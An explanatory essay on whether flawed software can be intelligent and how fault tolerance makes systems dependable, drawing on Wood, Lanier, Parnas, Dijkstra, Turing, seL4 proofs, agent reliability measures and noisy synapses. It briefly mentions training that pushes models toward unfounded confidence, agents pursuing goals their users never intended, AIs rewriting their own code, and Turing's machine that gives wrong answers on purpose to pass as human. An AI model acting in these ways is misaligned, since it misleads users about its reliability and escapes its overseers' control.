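# Whether flawed software can be intelligent, and whether fault tolerance can make it reliable

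## The argument and the terms it uses

Every large computer program contains mistakes. Programmers find some before release and users find others afterwards, but nobody expects to find them all. Artificial intelligence is also software, so a program complex enough to think as well as a person might be too faulty to work. People who reject this argument point out that the human brain thinks despite its many faults, and that engineers in one field have spent some seventy years building working machines from parts that break.

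In a January 2010 blog post, *AI, buggy software, and the Singularity*, the British futurist David Wood asked whether the fact that all software is buggy would prevent anyone from creating a viable human-level AI (Wood, 2010). (The Singularity is the hypothetical moment when machines start to improve themselves faster than people can follow.) He attributed this doubt to unnamed people with long experience of software, and he accepted their premise. He agreed that the more complex a system is, the more likely its components are to interact in a way that cripples it. But he rejected their conclusion on two grounds.

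One of Wood's points was that the quality of software depends on how much its users need quality. Makers of desktop software ship it with bugs because users grumble and find workarounds. Makers of mission-critical software put in more effort and reach a much higher standard. Wood also cited a Microsoft research project, by coincidence named Singularity, that aimed to bring ordinary computers closer to that standard. Its experimental operating system ran every program and device driver in a sealed compartment. Code in one compartment could not share memory with another or rewrite itself, so engineers could verify a good deal about its behaviour before it ran.

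Wood also argued that defects alone do not stop a thing from being intelligent. The brain has many, as he had described the previous August in *The human mind as a flawed creation of nature* (2009), a post on the psychologist Gary Marcus's book *Kluge*. He added that AI algorithms can include "aspects of fault tolerance", meaning the ability to keep working correctly when some parts are faulty. He gave this point one sentence and did not specify an algorithm or a kind of fault, although most of the difficulty lies in those details.

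A reader, Paul Beardow, saw some of it the same day. He agreed that bugs do not make a program totally unreliable, but noticed that Microsoft's project seemed to limit the effects of errors rather than eliminate them. He brought up aircraft, which rely on redundancy: more parts or copies than the task needs when nothing goes wrong. Redundant flight systems protect the passengers only if they don't all have the same bug. He also imagined an AI that loses an internal connection and keeps running, but produces wrong output. He asked whether anyone would trust it, or whether we would think it had "a logical mental disease".

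That April another commenter suggested that an AI could learn from its own mistakes and work around them. Wood agreed, and expected AIs to read their own source code, fix a bug, become a little more capable by doing so, and then fix a harder one, perhaps improving a lot in a single afternoon. This only works if the faulty system correctly judges what counts as a bug, which Beardow's patient might not do.

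### Two questions that are easy to run together

Wood's remark about the brain concerns whether a defective system can be intelligent, while Beardow's worry about trust concerns whether anyone can make such a system dependable. The brain is good evidence that intelligence can coexist with defects, but poor evidence that a defective mind is safe to rely on. In practice, people don't rely on one. Hospitals and airlines back up clever staff with checklists, second opinions and colleagues who are allowed to object.

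Keeping the questions apart requires defining each term. Intelligence here means competent performance over a wide range of tasks. Legg and Hutter use a similar definition in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where they try to express mathematically an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. "Human-level" means having the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, the standard Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) use in *A Definition of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). These definitions concern what a system can do, not whether it is conscious, understands anything as a person does, or has good goals. Some researchers object to such definitions, as Legg and Hutter expected.

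The standard account of dependability comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), defines it as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The paper also gives a more practical definition, in which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. What is acceptable depends on the job, so the same program may be dependable enough to suggest films but nowhere near dependable enough to prescribe drugs.

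Two systems can each succeed on 80% of their attempts and still differ greatly in consistency. Suppose the first always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so a user can learn which tasks not to give it. The second can solve any of the tasks but fails each one on one attempt in five, and nobody can tell which attempt will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure of consistency that distinguishes the two. If *p* is the share of repeated runs in which a system solves a given task, its score on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. The first system scores 1, and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

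Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other measures to AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps and see the results. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran every task five times. Accuracy rose steeply over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. They computed overall reliability from consistency, robustness to disturbance and how well a model's stated confidence matched its results. It rose moderately on a simulation of customer service and hardly at all on a more open-ended set of research and file-handling tasks. The newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules, but they still often failed tasks that they had solved on another run.

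The evidence is narrow, since the researchers used only two benchmarks and ran one software setup on each, but it is enough to show that competence does not automatically bring dependability. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant under supervision but unacceptable when it works alone.

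In 2026 four academics in San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson reported for the University of California that they held machine error should not preclude intelligence, since human error does not. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, who wrote *Kluge*, disputes this separation of intelligence from reliability. It counts reliability, flexibility and generality among the core properties of general intelligence, so a system that breaks when a user rewords a question has not shown general intelligence. It also objects to judging intelligence by behaviour alone, since very different processes can produce the same output.

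The argument about reliability is partly right. A system that failed at random most of the time would not be competent at anything, so even a definition of intelligence based on performance needs some minimum of reliability. But that minimum is well below what an aircraft or a hospital requires, and people who easily meet it still make mistakes every day. If "intelligent" also had to mean "dependable", the word would no longer fit most humans. It seems better to keep the two terms distinct and measure intelligence and dependability separately.

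### From fault to failure

Engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure", which are almost interchangeable in everyday speech, for three successive steps. A fault is a flaw in a part of a system, such as a wrong line of code or a dead component. An error is a wrong internal state or intermediate result that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the whole system does not do what it was meant to do. Most arguments about fault tolerance concern where in this sequence someone can stop a fault from leading to a failure.

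Suppose a library has a program that calculates due dates for books, and the programmer forgot about leap years. The missing rule is the fault. A fault introduced by the people or programs that wrote the software is usually called a defect, or bug. For almost four years the fault has no effect, and engineers call it dormant. Then, on 28 February 2028, a reader borrows a book for fourteen days. The program skips 29 February and stores a due date of 14 March in its memory instead of 13 March. That stored date is the error. If the program prints it on the reader's slip, that is a failure.

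The error may never reach the slip. The correct due date, 13 March 2028, is a Monday. If the library closes on Mondays and the program moves any due date that falls on a closed day to the next open one, the correct date becomes Tuesday 14 March, and the slip is right by luck. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell trace a programmer's mistake along the same path and make the same point: a fault causes an error only when the right input activates it, and the error does no harm until it reaches what the user receives. In their later paper, Avižienis and colleagues list the ways an error can disappear before then. The program may overwrite it or never use it, or redundancy in the system, intended or not, may stop it.

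The number of bugs in a program is a poor guide to how often it will fail. This weakens the step from "all software is buggy" to "no software can do this job", but does not remove the worry, because a dormant fault can become active at a very bad time.

### Random faults and design faults

The library could also get the wrong date if a stray particle changed one of the binary digits that store numbers in computer memory. Such a change is called a bit flip. The correct day, 13, is 1101 in binary. If the last digit flips, the day becomes 1100, which is 12. This is a random fault, which occurs by chance in individual parts. The missing leap-year rule is a design fault, which is in the plan or the code itself and therefore in every copy made from it.

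The bit flip and the leap-year bug both put a date that is off by one on the reader's slip, but they need very different remedies. If three computers calculate the date and take a majority vote, the bit flip will almost certainly affect only one of them, and the other two will outvote it. The leap-year bug will make all three produce 14 March, so the vote will not catch the error. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several copies fail together for the same reason. Beardow makes the same point about aircraft. According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical copies suit physical faults because hardware components tend to fail independently, but a design fault that reliably reappears calls for versions designed and built by separate teams.

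The qualification "reliably reappears" is important because most of the design faults left in large, complex programs are what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive. These faults are triggered only by a rare combination of internal conditions and outside requests, and engineers struggle to reproduce them. Some design faults therefore behave in practice like chance events, and returning to an earlier saved state and trying again will often get past them because the combination does not recur.

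### How a neural network differs from a hand-written program

Programmers wrote the library program line by line, so a programmer can find where the leap-year rule should be. Most modern AI systems are instead built around a neural network, a large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that no programmer chose.

Each unit of the network takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). Its output then goes to units in later layers. In a language model, the network's inputs represent a stretch of text, and its outputs are probabilities for what comes next.

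People write the code that carries out this arithmetic, but training sets the weights. They start random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program feeds in an example and calculates a number, the loss, that measures how wrong the prediction was. For each weight, it then works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η × (∂L/∂w), where *L* is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small number that scales the change.

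A network with one weight can illustrate this. Suppose its formula is *prediction* = *w* × *input*, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the prediction is 2, and the loss, measured as the square of the error, is 16. The rate of change of the loss with respect to the weight is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.8, to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76. The next step raises the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it towards 3, where the loss is zero, without anyone having entered that value. Training a large model repeats this procedure on enormous amounts of text, for all the weights at once, and developers usually add later rounds that reward the answers they prefer.

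A network trained this way may handle leap years correctly, but no line of its code contains the rule. Whatever the network has in place of a rule lies in the weights, usually spread over many of them and mixed up with everything else, so a proofreader cannot check it by reading. On the other hand, the hand-written code can be small relative to what the system does, so intuitions about bugs per thousand lines of code do not carry over directly.

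### Where an AI system can be flawed

Such a system can go wrong in its hardware, its code, its weights or its objective.

Most hardware faults are random, such as a flipped bit or a worn-out chip, but manufacturers also ship processors with design faults. Code covers both the program that trains the network and the program that later runs it, and bugs in either are ordinary design faults.

The weights fit the old categories of random fault and design fault less neatly. A bit flip in one machine's copy is a random fault. But training may also leave the network with an error about medicine, or a weakness on some kind of question. No one designed that flaw, but the developer copies the same weights onto every machine, so a vote among three copies won't correct it. For the purposes of redundancy, it behaves as a design fault.

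The objective is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase or reduce, such as the loss above or a score from human raters. It can be the wrong quantity even when every chip and every line of code works perfectly. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, for example, training will push the model towards confident answers, even where it has no grounds for confidence. Older engineering has a similar problem, the specification fault, in which a system matches its written description exactly but users still find the result unacceptable. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people may recognise such a failure only after it has happened.

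Flaws can also spread from one of these places to another. A bug in the training program, or a chip that miscalculates during training, can leave flaws in the weights that remain after someone fixes the bug or replaces the chip. A badly chosen objective also shapes the weights, and may do so without any of the usual signs of trouble. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and robust, and report its confidence accurately, yet still pursue goals that its user never intended.

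## The case that complex software is too defective to be intelligent

Wood did not name the experienced software people whose doubts he answered, but by the time he wrote, several people who designed or tested software for a living had published reasons to think that software could not grow into a mind, or that nobody could trust it with the hardest jobs. Much of their case rests on the intuition that more parts mean more mistakes, which simple arithmetic makes precise.

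### The arithmetic of many parts

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set out the arithmetic in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*. A very large program consists of a large number of components, *n*. If each component has a probability *p* of being right, the probability *P* that the whole program is right satisfies

*P* ≤ *p*ⁿ

Suppose programmers get 999 of every 1,000 components right, so *p* is 0.999. A program with 1,000 components then has at most a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. With 10,000 components, the chance is below 0.01%. To have a 90% chance of no mistakes in 10,000 components, the programmers could get only about one component in 95,000 wrong, and this requirement gets stricter with every component they add.

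Dijkstra argued that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His university had a computer that multiplied 27-bit numbers, which makes 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, testing this one simple piece of equipment completely would take about 30,000 years. He did not regard large programs as hopeless, though, and proposed writing programs in a form that lets people prove them correct.

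The formula gives the chance that a program contains no faults, which equals the chance that it does its job only if every component is necessary. A program with 10,000 components and *p* = 0.999 has ten faulty components on average. If any one of them stops it, the program almost never works. If it can carry on with up to 20 faulty components, it works 99.8% of the time. This calculation assumes that faults are independent and that no component matters more than another, which makes it optimistic for any real program.

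### Software that "breaks before it bends"

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, thought that flawed software mostly can't be intelligent. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he argued against colleagues who expected computers to overtake people, perhaps around 2020, because hardware kept getting faster. He accepted that the speed available for a given price doubled about every year and a half, the trend known as Moore's Law, but denied that software improved with it. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster in every respect, but the same task took all night.

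Part of the explanation is mathematical. For many procedures, doubling the data more than doubles the work. Comparing every file with every other, for example, takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 files and about two million for 2,000. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and the capacity of Lanier's hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them. But he put much of the blame on what he called brittleness, meaning that software "breaks before it bends." A small mistake can stop a whole program, so programmers have to get everything exactly right, although the world around them works by approximation and chance. As a program grows, it accumulates old code that different people wrote for different purposes, and programmers spend more of their effort on small incompatibilities between the pieces.

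He later developed the point by comparing programs to genes in *The Gory Antigora*, an essay for Cato Unbound. He argued that a small change to an animal's DNA usually makes little or no difference to the animal, so evolution can build on such changes, whereas a small change to a program too often causes a crash from which nobody learns anything.

Lanier's central question in 2000 was whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because the difficulty is intrinsic to software. Better programmers, or machines, might eliminate human mistakes, but a machine that rewrites its own code will still face any intrinsic difficulty. Lanier did not claim to know the answer, but he offered what he called metaphorical support for the view that the difficulty is intrinsic. In every example he knew, a thing that can change fast can't change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug,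 but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He also suspected that machines would share some of human programmers' bad habits. Planning ahead to make later work easier is slow and expensive, so any programmer on a deadline, human or machine, tends to leave the next one a worse program.

David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for years on programs for military aircraft, had already given a better reason than the analogy with germs and owls to think that the difficulty is intrinsic. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he pointed out that most traditional engineering deals with continuous behaviour, where a small change in input causes a correspondingly small change in output. If a bridge holds a 10-tonne lorry and a 20-tonne lorry, it will hold a 15-tonne lorry. But a program that correctly handles orders for 10 items and for 20 may still crash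 on an order for 15, because someone wrote a special rule for that number and got it wrong.

Computer hardware also jumps between separate states, but engineers build it from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit completely. Software seldom has this kind of repetition, it has far too many states to test, and the mathematics of continuous change doesn't apply to it. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

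The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of Lanier's targets, denied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that complex software has to be brittle. He cited software that lands aircraft and software that monitors patients in critical care. He knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused, and remarked that nobody could say the same of human pilots. Wood later made a similar point about mission-critical software. Kurzweil also estimated, from forty years of writing software, that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, which was much slower than hardware's growth but still exponential.

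The six-year figure is one man's impression of his own teams. The landing software is better evidence, because it shows that a complex program need not break down often. But engineers can describe its job precisely in advance and rehearse for it almost endlessly. A machine with human-level intelligence would have to cope with jobs that nobody had described to it.

### A program that has to work the first time

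Parnas wrote about the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, which nobody could test under real conditions. The initiative grew out of President Reagan's 1983 call for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Its software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct the weapons. Parnas sat on the panel that advised on this software, but he resigned in June 1985 and argued in eight short essays that nobody could ever trust it.

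In his account, programmers make software reliable by repeatedly testing and correcting it. They don't expect it to work the first time. They release it when new errors turn up slowly enough for managers to accept, and keep correcting it while it is in use. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Missile-defence software couldn't be corrected this way, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would end before anyone could fix a bug.

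Parnas also considered "fail-soft" software, which keeps working after some of its components fail. He had seen it succeed only under four conditions:

- Engineers can predict the likely failures from past history.
- Component failures are rare and statistically independent.
- The system has capacity to spare.
- A missed deadline does no lasting harm.

Missile defence met none of these conditions. They also apply to other software, because they describe when a program can tolerate the 20 faulty components in the earlier example.

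John McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI research, objected in a letter that July, citing as a counterexample the program that AT&T switched on when the American telephone network moved to electronic switching. He put it at 50 million lines of code, with 14,000 interconnections against an estimated 4,500 for missile defence, and it worked from the start although no one had tested it "in battle". The size deserves little weight, since in a draft from the same week, *Computing for SDI* (1985), McCarthy had put the same program at about 10 million instructions. He made a stronger point in the draft, that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. But a telephone network comes much closer to meeting Parnas's conditions than missile defence does. Its engineers had long experience of how it fails, a dropped call seldom does lasting harm, and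 no enemy is trying to deceive it with decoys.

This dispute was about trust. Parnas had a low opinion of the AI of his day, which relied on rules that programmers collected from human experts, and he complained that "one never knows when the program will fail". Rabanser and colleagues found much the same fault in current agents. But his main argument allows for a very capable program that nobody should rely on in an emergency, and for one that becomes dependable through years of use and correction, as most useful software has. A chatbot's developer can quickly correct it after it fails, but if an AI is given a job that nobody can rehearse, its owners face the problem Parnas described.

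### Testing a mind

James Bach (2007), a professional software tester, approached the Singularity as a testing problem in *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*. He asked what the features of an artificial intelligence are, how anyone would test them, and how anyone would know that human intelligence has no subtle, unidentified features. He thought that people who don't know what intelligence is will easily mistake an imitation for the real thing, just as people who don't know how a Ferrari works would mistake a wax carving for the car. In a reply to a reader, he added that nobody could credibly claim to have emulated a human brain without thorough testing, and that this would need "something like a specification that is known to represent the human mind", which he did not expect anyone to produce.

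This is a strong objection to the claim that a program reproduces a human mind, but a weaker one to the claim that a program is widely competent. Medical schools examine their students without having a specification of their minds. But examinations only take samples, so Dijkstra's warning about testing applies to them too, and those who do well may still have weaknesses that no examiner thought of. Bach similarly wrote that a computer's victory at chess is no evidence that it can help with your taxes.

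One of his two further arguments is a regress. Programs are much less sophisticated than the humans who write them, so a master program that could threaten humanity would need an even more masterful program to debug it, and that program would need another, without end. Lanier had noticed a version of this problem in *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality of Cats and Apples* (2003). Internet software resends lost data, a method that relies on the designers' assumption that the resending code is correct. Lanier observed that some of the code in a large program is always faulty, so error correction can lead to "infinite regresses".

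Bach also argued that more complex technologies are more prone to break down, and predicted that progress towards the Singularity would therefore run into a "Complexity Barrier". The energy and resources needed to get past it would "approach infinity". He gave no measurements to support this. In the comments below the post he was milder, and hoped that small reliability problems would slow AI down while people patiently overcame or evaded them. Such a slowdown is much more plausible than a need for infinite resources, but it would not stop people from eventually building an intelligent machine.

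### Proof, and where the regress stops

A checker often doesn't have to be cleverer than whatever it checks, contrary to the assumption behind Bach's regress. Solving a hard sudoku takes skill, but a child can check a finished one by looking for repeated digits. Similarly, a mathematical proof may be very hard to find, but a small program can check each step against fixed rules.

Engineers have used mathematical proof to verify real software. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do and then proved that its C code does exactly that. On some types of processor, the proofs extend to the machine code that the chip runs. For some versions, the developers also proved security properties, for example that one program can't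 alter another's data without permission.

The developers report that no defect of this kind has appeared in about 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since they completed the main proof in 2009. If each line had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 10,000 were right would be about one in 22,000. That arithmetic still holds, but the proof has raised each line's chance of being right extremely close to 100%.

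This is the developers' own account, though they also cite outsiders who tested CompCert, a program with a similar proof that translates C into machine code. The testers used six years of processor time on it, and it was the only such translator they tried in which their tool found no wrong code. Parnas wrote in 1985 that the proved programs he knew of were well under 500 lines long. Proved programs have become much longer since then, but they are still far short of the 10 million lines in McCarthy's arguments.

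*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions on which the proofs of the seL4 kernel depend. The developers assume that the hardware works as their model predicts. They also assume that about 340 lines of low-level code on one family of processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, are correct. If a cosmic ray changes the memory, the proof no longer applies. These gaps matter in practice, since the developers have found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. They worry much less about the proof checker, because they chose one with as little critical code as possible and a separate small tool can check its results. The chain of programs checking other programs therefore ends at one small enough for people to inspect.

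Bach's demand for a specification still stands. Parnas made the same objection to proofs of missile-defence software, arguing that a proof means nothing without a specification and that a written specification may itself be wrong. The seL4 developers still run tests, partly to find out whether their specification describes what they intended. They can at least write one for a kernel, but nobody has a comparable specification of good medical advice. Engineers could prove that a program multiplies a neural network's weights correctly, but the network might still recommend the wrong drug.

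### Hand-written code and trained networks

Lanier's complaint was about code written by hand, and by 2003 he had a hypothesis about why it is brittle. Most software works by protocols, in which each bit's meaning depends on its place in a sequence agreed between sender and receiver, so a small error can ruin everything that follows. Pattern recognition, which he thought closer to how brains work, weighs many measurements together and expects some to be slightly wrong. He had seen software track faces well this way. He hoped that people would one day build large programs from modules that recognise each other as patterns, but stressed that the idea was untested. In the Cato Unbound essay he called the nature of software a "wild card" because his doubts about runaway technology would lapse if someone eliminated brittleness, though he warned that many researchers had already misjudged the problem.

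Kurzweil similarly argued in 2001 that self-organising methods such as neural networks can make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. Even Bach thought that an interesting artificial intelligence could only emerge in a "networked soup of neuron-like agents". He expected growing one to be delicate and buggy, and thought the result might be really smart, or might be crazy and tell lies. So the sceptics' best arguments apply most directly to explicitly programmed software, which neither of them expected to become intelligent.

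However, a trained network does not automatically escape Parnas's argument. Its arithmetic is mostly continuous, so in principle a small change in the input can't make the output jump, but it can make the output change steeply. If each of ten layers triples a difference, a change of 0.01 at the input becomes 3¹⁰ × 0.01, or about 590, at the output. A language model must also pick a single word, and a tiny shift in the probabilities can change which word it picks, after which the text may go in a different direction. The network also runs on ordinary hand-written software, with all the brittleness that Lanier complained of. Finding out whether such a system degrades gradually or fails abruptly requires measurement.

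### What the case predicts

If all complex computation is brittle, corrupting a small share of a trained network's weights should make its performance collapse. Performance should instead decline gradually as the damage grows if brittleness is mainly a property of hand-written code.

If Bach's barrier exists, developers will need more and more effort for each gain in competence as their systems become more complex, until the gains stop. The strongest form of the case also implies that ordinary bugs will keep AI systems from working well long before they approach human performance. One competent system with a long list of known bugs would refute that claim, but it would not resolve Parnas's doubts about trust.

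The most exact prediction comes from multiplying the success rates of the steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and every step is necessary, it should finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. An agent that does much better must be noticing and repairing its mistakes, or many of its steps were unnecessary. If Bach's regress argument is right, adding a second program to check the agent's work should help little, because the checker's mistakes would need checking too.

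## The case that a flawed system can be intelligent: Turing and the human brain

In February 1947, when hardly any computers existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued against demanding flawless machines in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society. The lecture, which a later collection of his writings includes as *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, was about a computer he had designed but nobody had yet built. He imagined a machine that alters its own instructions until it does its job in ways its builders had not foreseen, like a pupil who adds much to what the master taught. He thought people would have to call such a machine intelligent. He then considered a mathematical objection to the idea of machine intelligence.

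### Infallible or intelligent

In the 1930s, logicians including Turing proved that for some logical systems no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built to do this will sometimes never reach an answer. The objection was that a human mathematician who got stuck would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually, so people would have an ability that machines must lack.

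Turing later restated the result directly in terms of machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Suppose machine A is meant to answer correctly every question of the form "Will this machine ever answer yes?", where each question comes with a description of some machine. Someone can then build machine B, which runs a copy of A on the question of whether B will ever answer yes, and does the opposite. B answers yes if A's answer is no, and answers no and switches itself off if A's answer is yes, so A is wrong in both cases. A can avoid the mistake only by never answering. Faster hardware or cleaner code would not help, because someone can build a new B for every new A.

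In the 1947 lecture Turing replied that people should give the machine "fair play". Its designers could have it occasionally give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and we tend to overlook it and give them another chance. "In other words then," he concluded, "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that the theorems set no limit on how much intelligence a machine may show if it is not expected to be infallible.

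*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) points out that Turing's critics started from the fact that machines can't do some things and concluded that people can do things machines can't. Turing replied in 1950 that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. Someone who stumps a machine with a question designed to trick it has beaten only that machine, and another machine may well answer it correctly.

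Turing's remark holds only if "infallible" means always giving an answer as well as never giving a wrong one, because a machine that stays silent whenever it can't be sure makes no mistakes. The theorem gives a reason to drop infallibility in this sense as a requirement for intelligence, since no machine could meet it and no person does. It doesn't show that an intelligent machine must err often, or that mistakes are a sign of intelligence.

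Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, proved a related result about the choice between giving no answer and giving a wrong one. In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in the shortest possible time. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the answer is to use only the faster one, for two seconds. But the same rates can be described in other ways, such as by programs that print closer and closer approximations to them. No general method can tell from two such programs whether the rates are equal or one is very slightly larger, yet the right choice of treatment depends on which rate is larger.

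Bastounis and colleagues showed that a specialised AI can solve every problem in such a collection if each problem is always worded the same way. An AI that accepts every equivalent wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. To be both consistent and trustworthy, it must sometimes answer "I don't know". They also showed that such an AI can exist. The user sets a time limit, within which the AI either returns a correct answer with a proof or gives up. Given a long enough limit, it answers every problem in the collection except one, which has more than one solution.

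The theorem concerns worst cases. The sentences that Bastounis and colleagues construct to defeat a given AI may be slightly longer than the AI's entire program, although shorter ones also exist. So the theorem doesn't estimate how often an AI would answer a doctor's ordinary question wrongly. It does show that a designer can have an AI give no answer where it would otherwise make a mistake. A designer who cares most about trust will prefer this, but Turing, who was arguing about intelligence, accepted the mistakes.

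Turing gave a more everyday reason for tolerating them in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report in the same collection. He retold the story of the young Gauss, whose schoolteacher asked him to add up 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54. Gauss wrote down 483 at once, presumably because he had noticed that the numbers rise in equal steps and multiplied how many there are (14) by their average (34.5). Turing then imagined a test with five sums of this kind and a sixth that only looks like one: 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. The ninth number is 112, but the pattern requires 111. A boy using the shortcut would write 1,887, while duller children who added the numbers one at a time would get the right answer, 1,888.

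### Mistakes by a machine in perfect order

Some of Turing's contemporaries had the opposite complaint to Bach's and Lanier's, and listed making mistakes among the things a machine could never do. In Turing's imitation game, a questioner tries to tell from typed answers whether a person or a machine is replying. These critics thought the questioner could identify the machine by setting it a few sums, because its answers would be too accurate. Turing replied that the machine could give some wrong answers on purpose. One of the sample answers in his paper, to the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. He also thought the critics had confused two kinds of mistake.

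Turing distinguished "errors of functioning" from "errors of conclusion". A machine makes an error of functioning when a mechanical or electrical fault causes it to behave differently from how its designers intended. It makes an error of conclusion when its output has a meaning and that meaning is false. A machine with no faults can still make errors of conclusion, for example by repeatedly typing "0 = 1". Engineers, who distinguish between faults, errors and failures, would usually count an error of conclusion as a failure, because it is a wrong output.

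Turing's less perverse example was a machine that uses scientific induction, drawing general conclusions from particular cases. Such a method must sometimes go wrong. Most English children, he remarked, decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Their brains are working properly, and they have generalised sensibly from the people they have met.

Repairing a program can't remove mistakes like this. Suppose that 95 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms have one disease, the other 5 have a rarer one, and no available test tells the two diseases apart. A program designed to be right as often as possible should name the more common disease every time, and it will be wrong about 5 patients in 100. Its programmers can't reduce that error by checking their code, because no program could do better with the same information. Turing also noted, near the end of the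 1950 paper, that anything a machine learns must fall short of complete certainty, because otherwise the machine could never unlearn it.

Ordinary software bugs don't fit neatly into this scheme. The computer that applied the library's faulty leap-year rule followed its instructions exactly, so by Turing's definition the wrong date was an error of conclusion. But a programmer can correct that rule without losing anything, whereas nobody can make induction safe without defeating its purpose. Turing gave good reasons to accept that an intelligent machine will make some unavoidable mistakes. Those reasons don't show that a machine could be intelligent with a program full of avoidable mistakes, which is what the sceptics doubted. To show that, we need an example of something both badly flawed and intelligent.

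### Parts that fail half the time

A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre that ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. When the spike arrives, the synapse may release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which changes the voltage in the next neuron. If enough of these changes push the voltage over a threshold, that neuron fires its own spike.

*Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, a review by Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), reports that most synapses fail to release neurotransmitter about half the time when a signal arrives. The average probability of release ranges from 20% to 80% at synapses in the central nervous system, and experiments in living animals point to the lower end. *Biophysical properties of presynaptic short-term plasticity in hippocampal neurons* gives a similar range, 20% to 70%, for the hippocampus, a part of the brain important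 for memory. Even a successful release has an unpredictable effect, because the packets of neurotransmitter vary in content and the receptors on the other side respond partly by chance.

Engineers would reject a memory chip that lost one message in a million. Connections between neurons fail far more often, even though many have several release sites. According to *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, the chance that no site releases anything is still about 30% to 40% in connections with as many as ten sites. If the ten sites act independently, each must respond to only about one spike in ten, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

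If 1,000 synapses each transmit with a probability of 0.5, Dijkstra's formula gives a chance of 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹, that all of them transmit at once. People can still think, so thinking can't depend on every synapse transmitting at once.

The brain copes with unreliable neurons mainly by spreading each job over many of them, which neuroscientists call population coding. Suppose that 1,000 neurons each register the direction in which a ball is moving, and that each is typically off by 30 degrees. If their errors are independent, the average of all 1,000 is typically off by 30 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.95 degrees. Neurons die over a lifetime, but if 100 of the 1,000 die, the typical error rises only to 1 degree. This gradual loss of performance as damage grows is called graceful degradation.

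There is evidence that the brain averages in this way. When researchers isolate a neuron and drive it directly with an electric current, it responds very reliably, with timing precise to a millisecond or less. In some experiments, neurons in the working cortex are just as precise despite their unreliable synapses. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* suggests that this is because synapses fail largely independently of one another, so the noise cancels out when a neuron adds up many inputs. Rusakov and colleagues note that the most dependable synapses, such as those between nerve and muscle, consist of many undependable release sites.

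Averaging has a limit, though, because neurons also share some of their noise. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* explains that variation in neural activity is typically correlated between neurons. If the errors of the 1,000 neurons in the example have a correlation of just 0.1, their average is typically off by about 9.5 degrees instead of 0.95, which is no better than the average of ten independent neurons. Adding another million neurons would barely help, because averaging doesn't remove errors they share, just as a vote among three computers can't correct the leap-year bug if all three have it.

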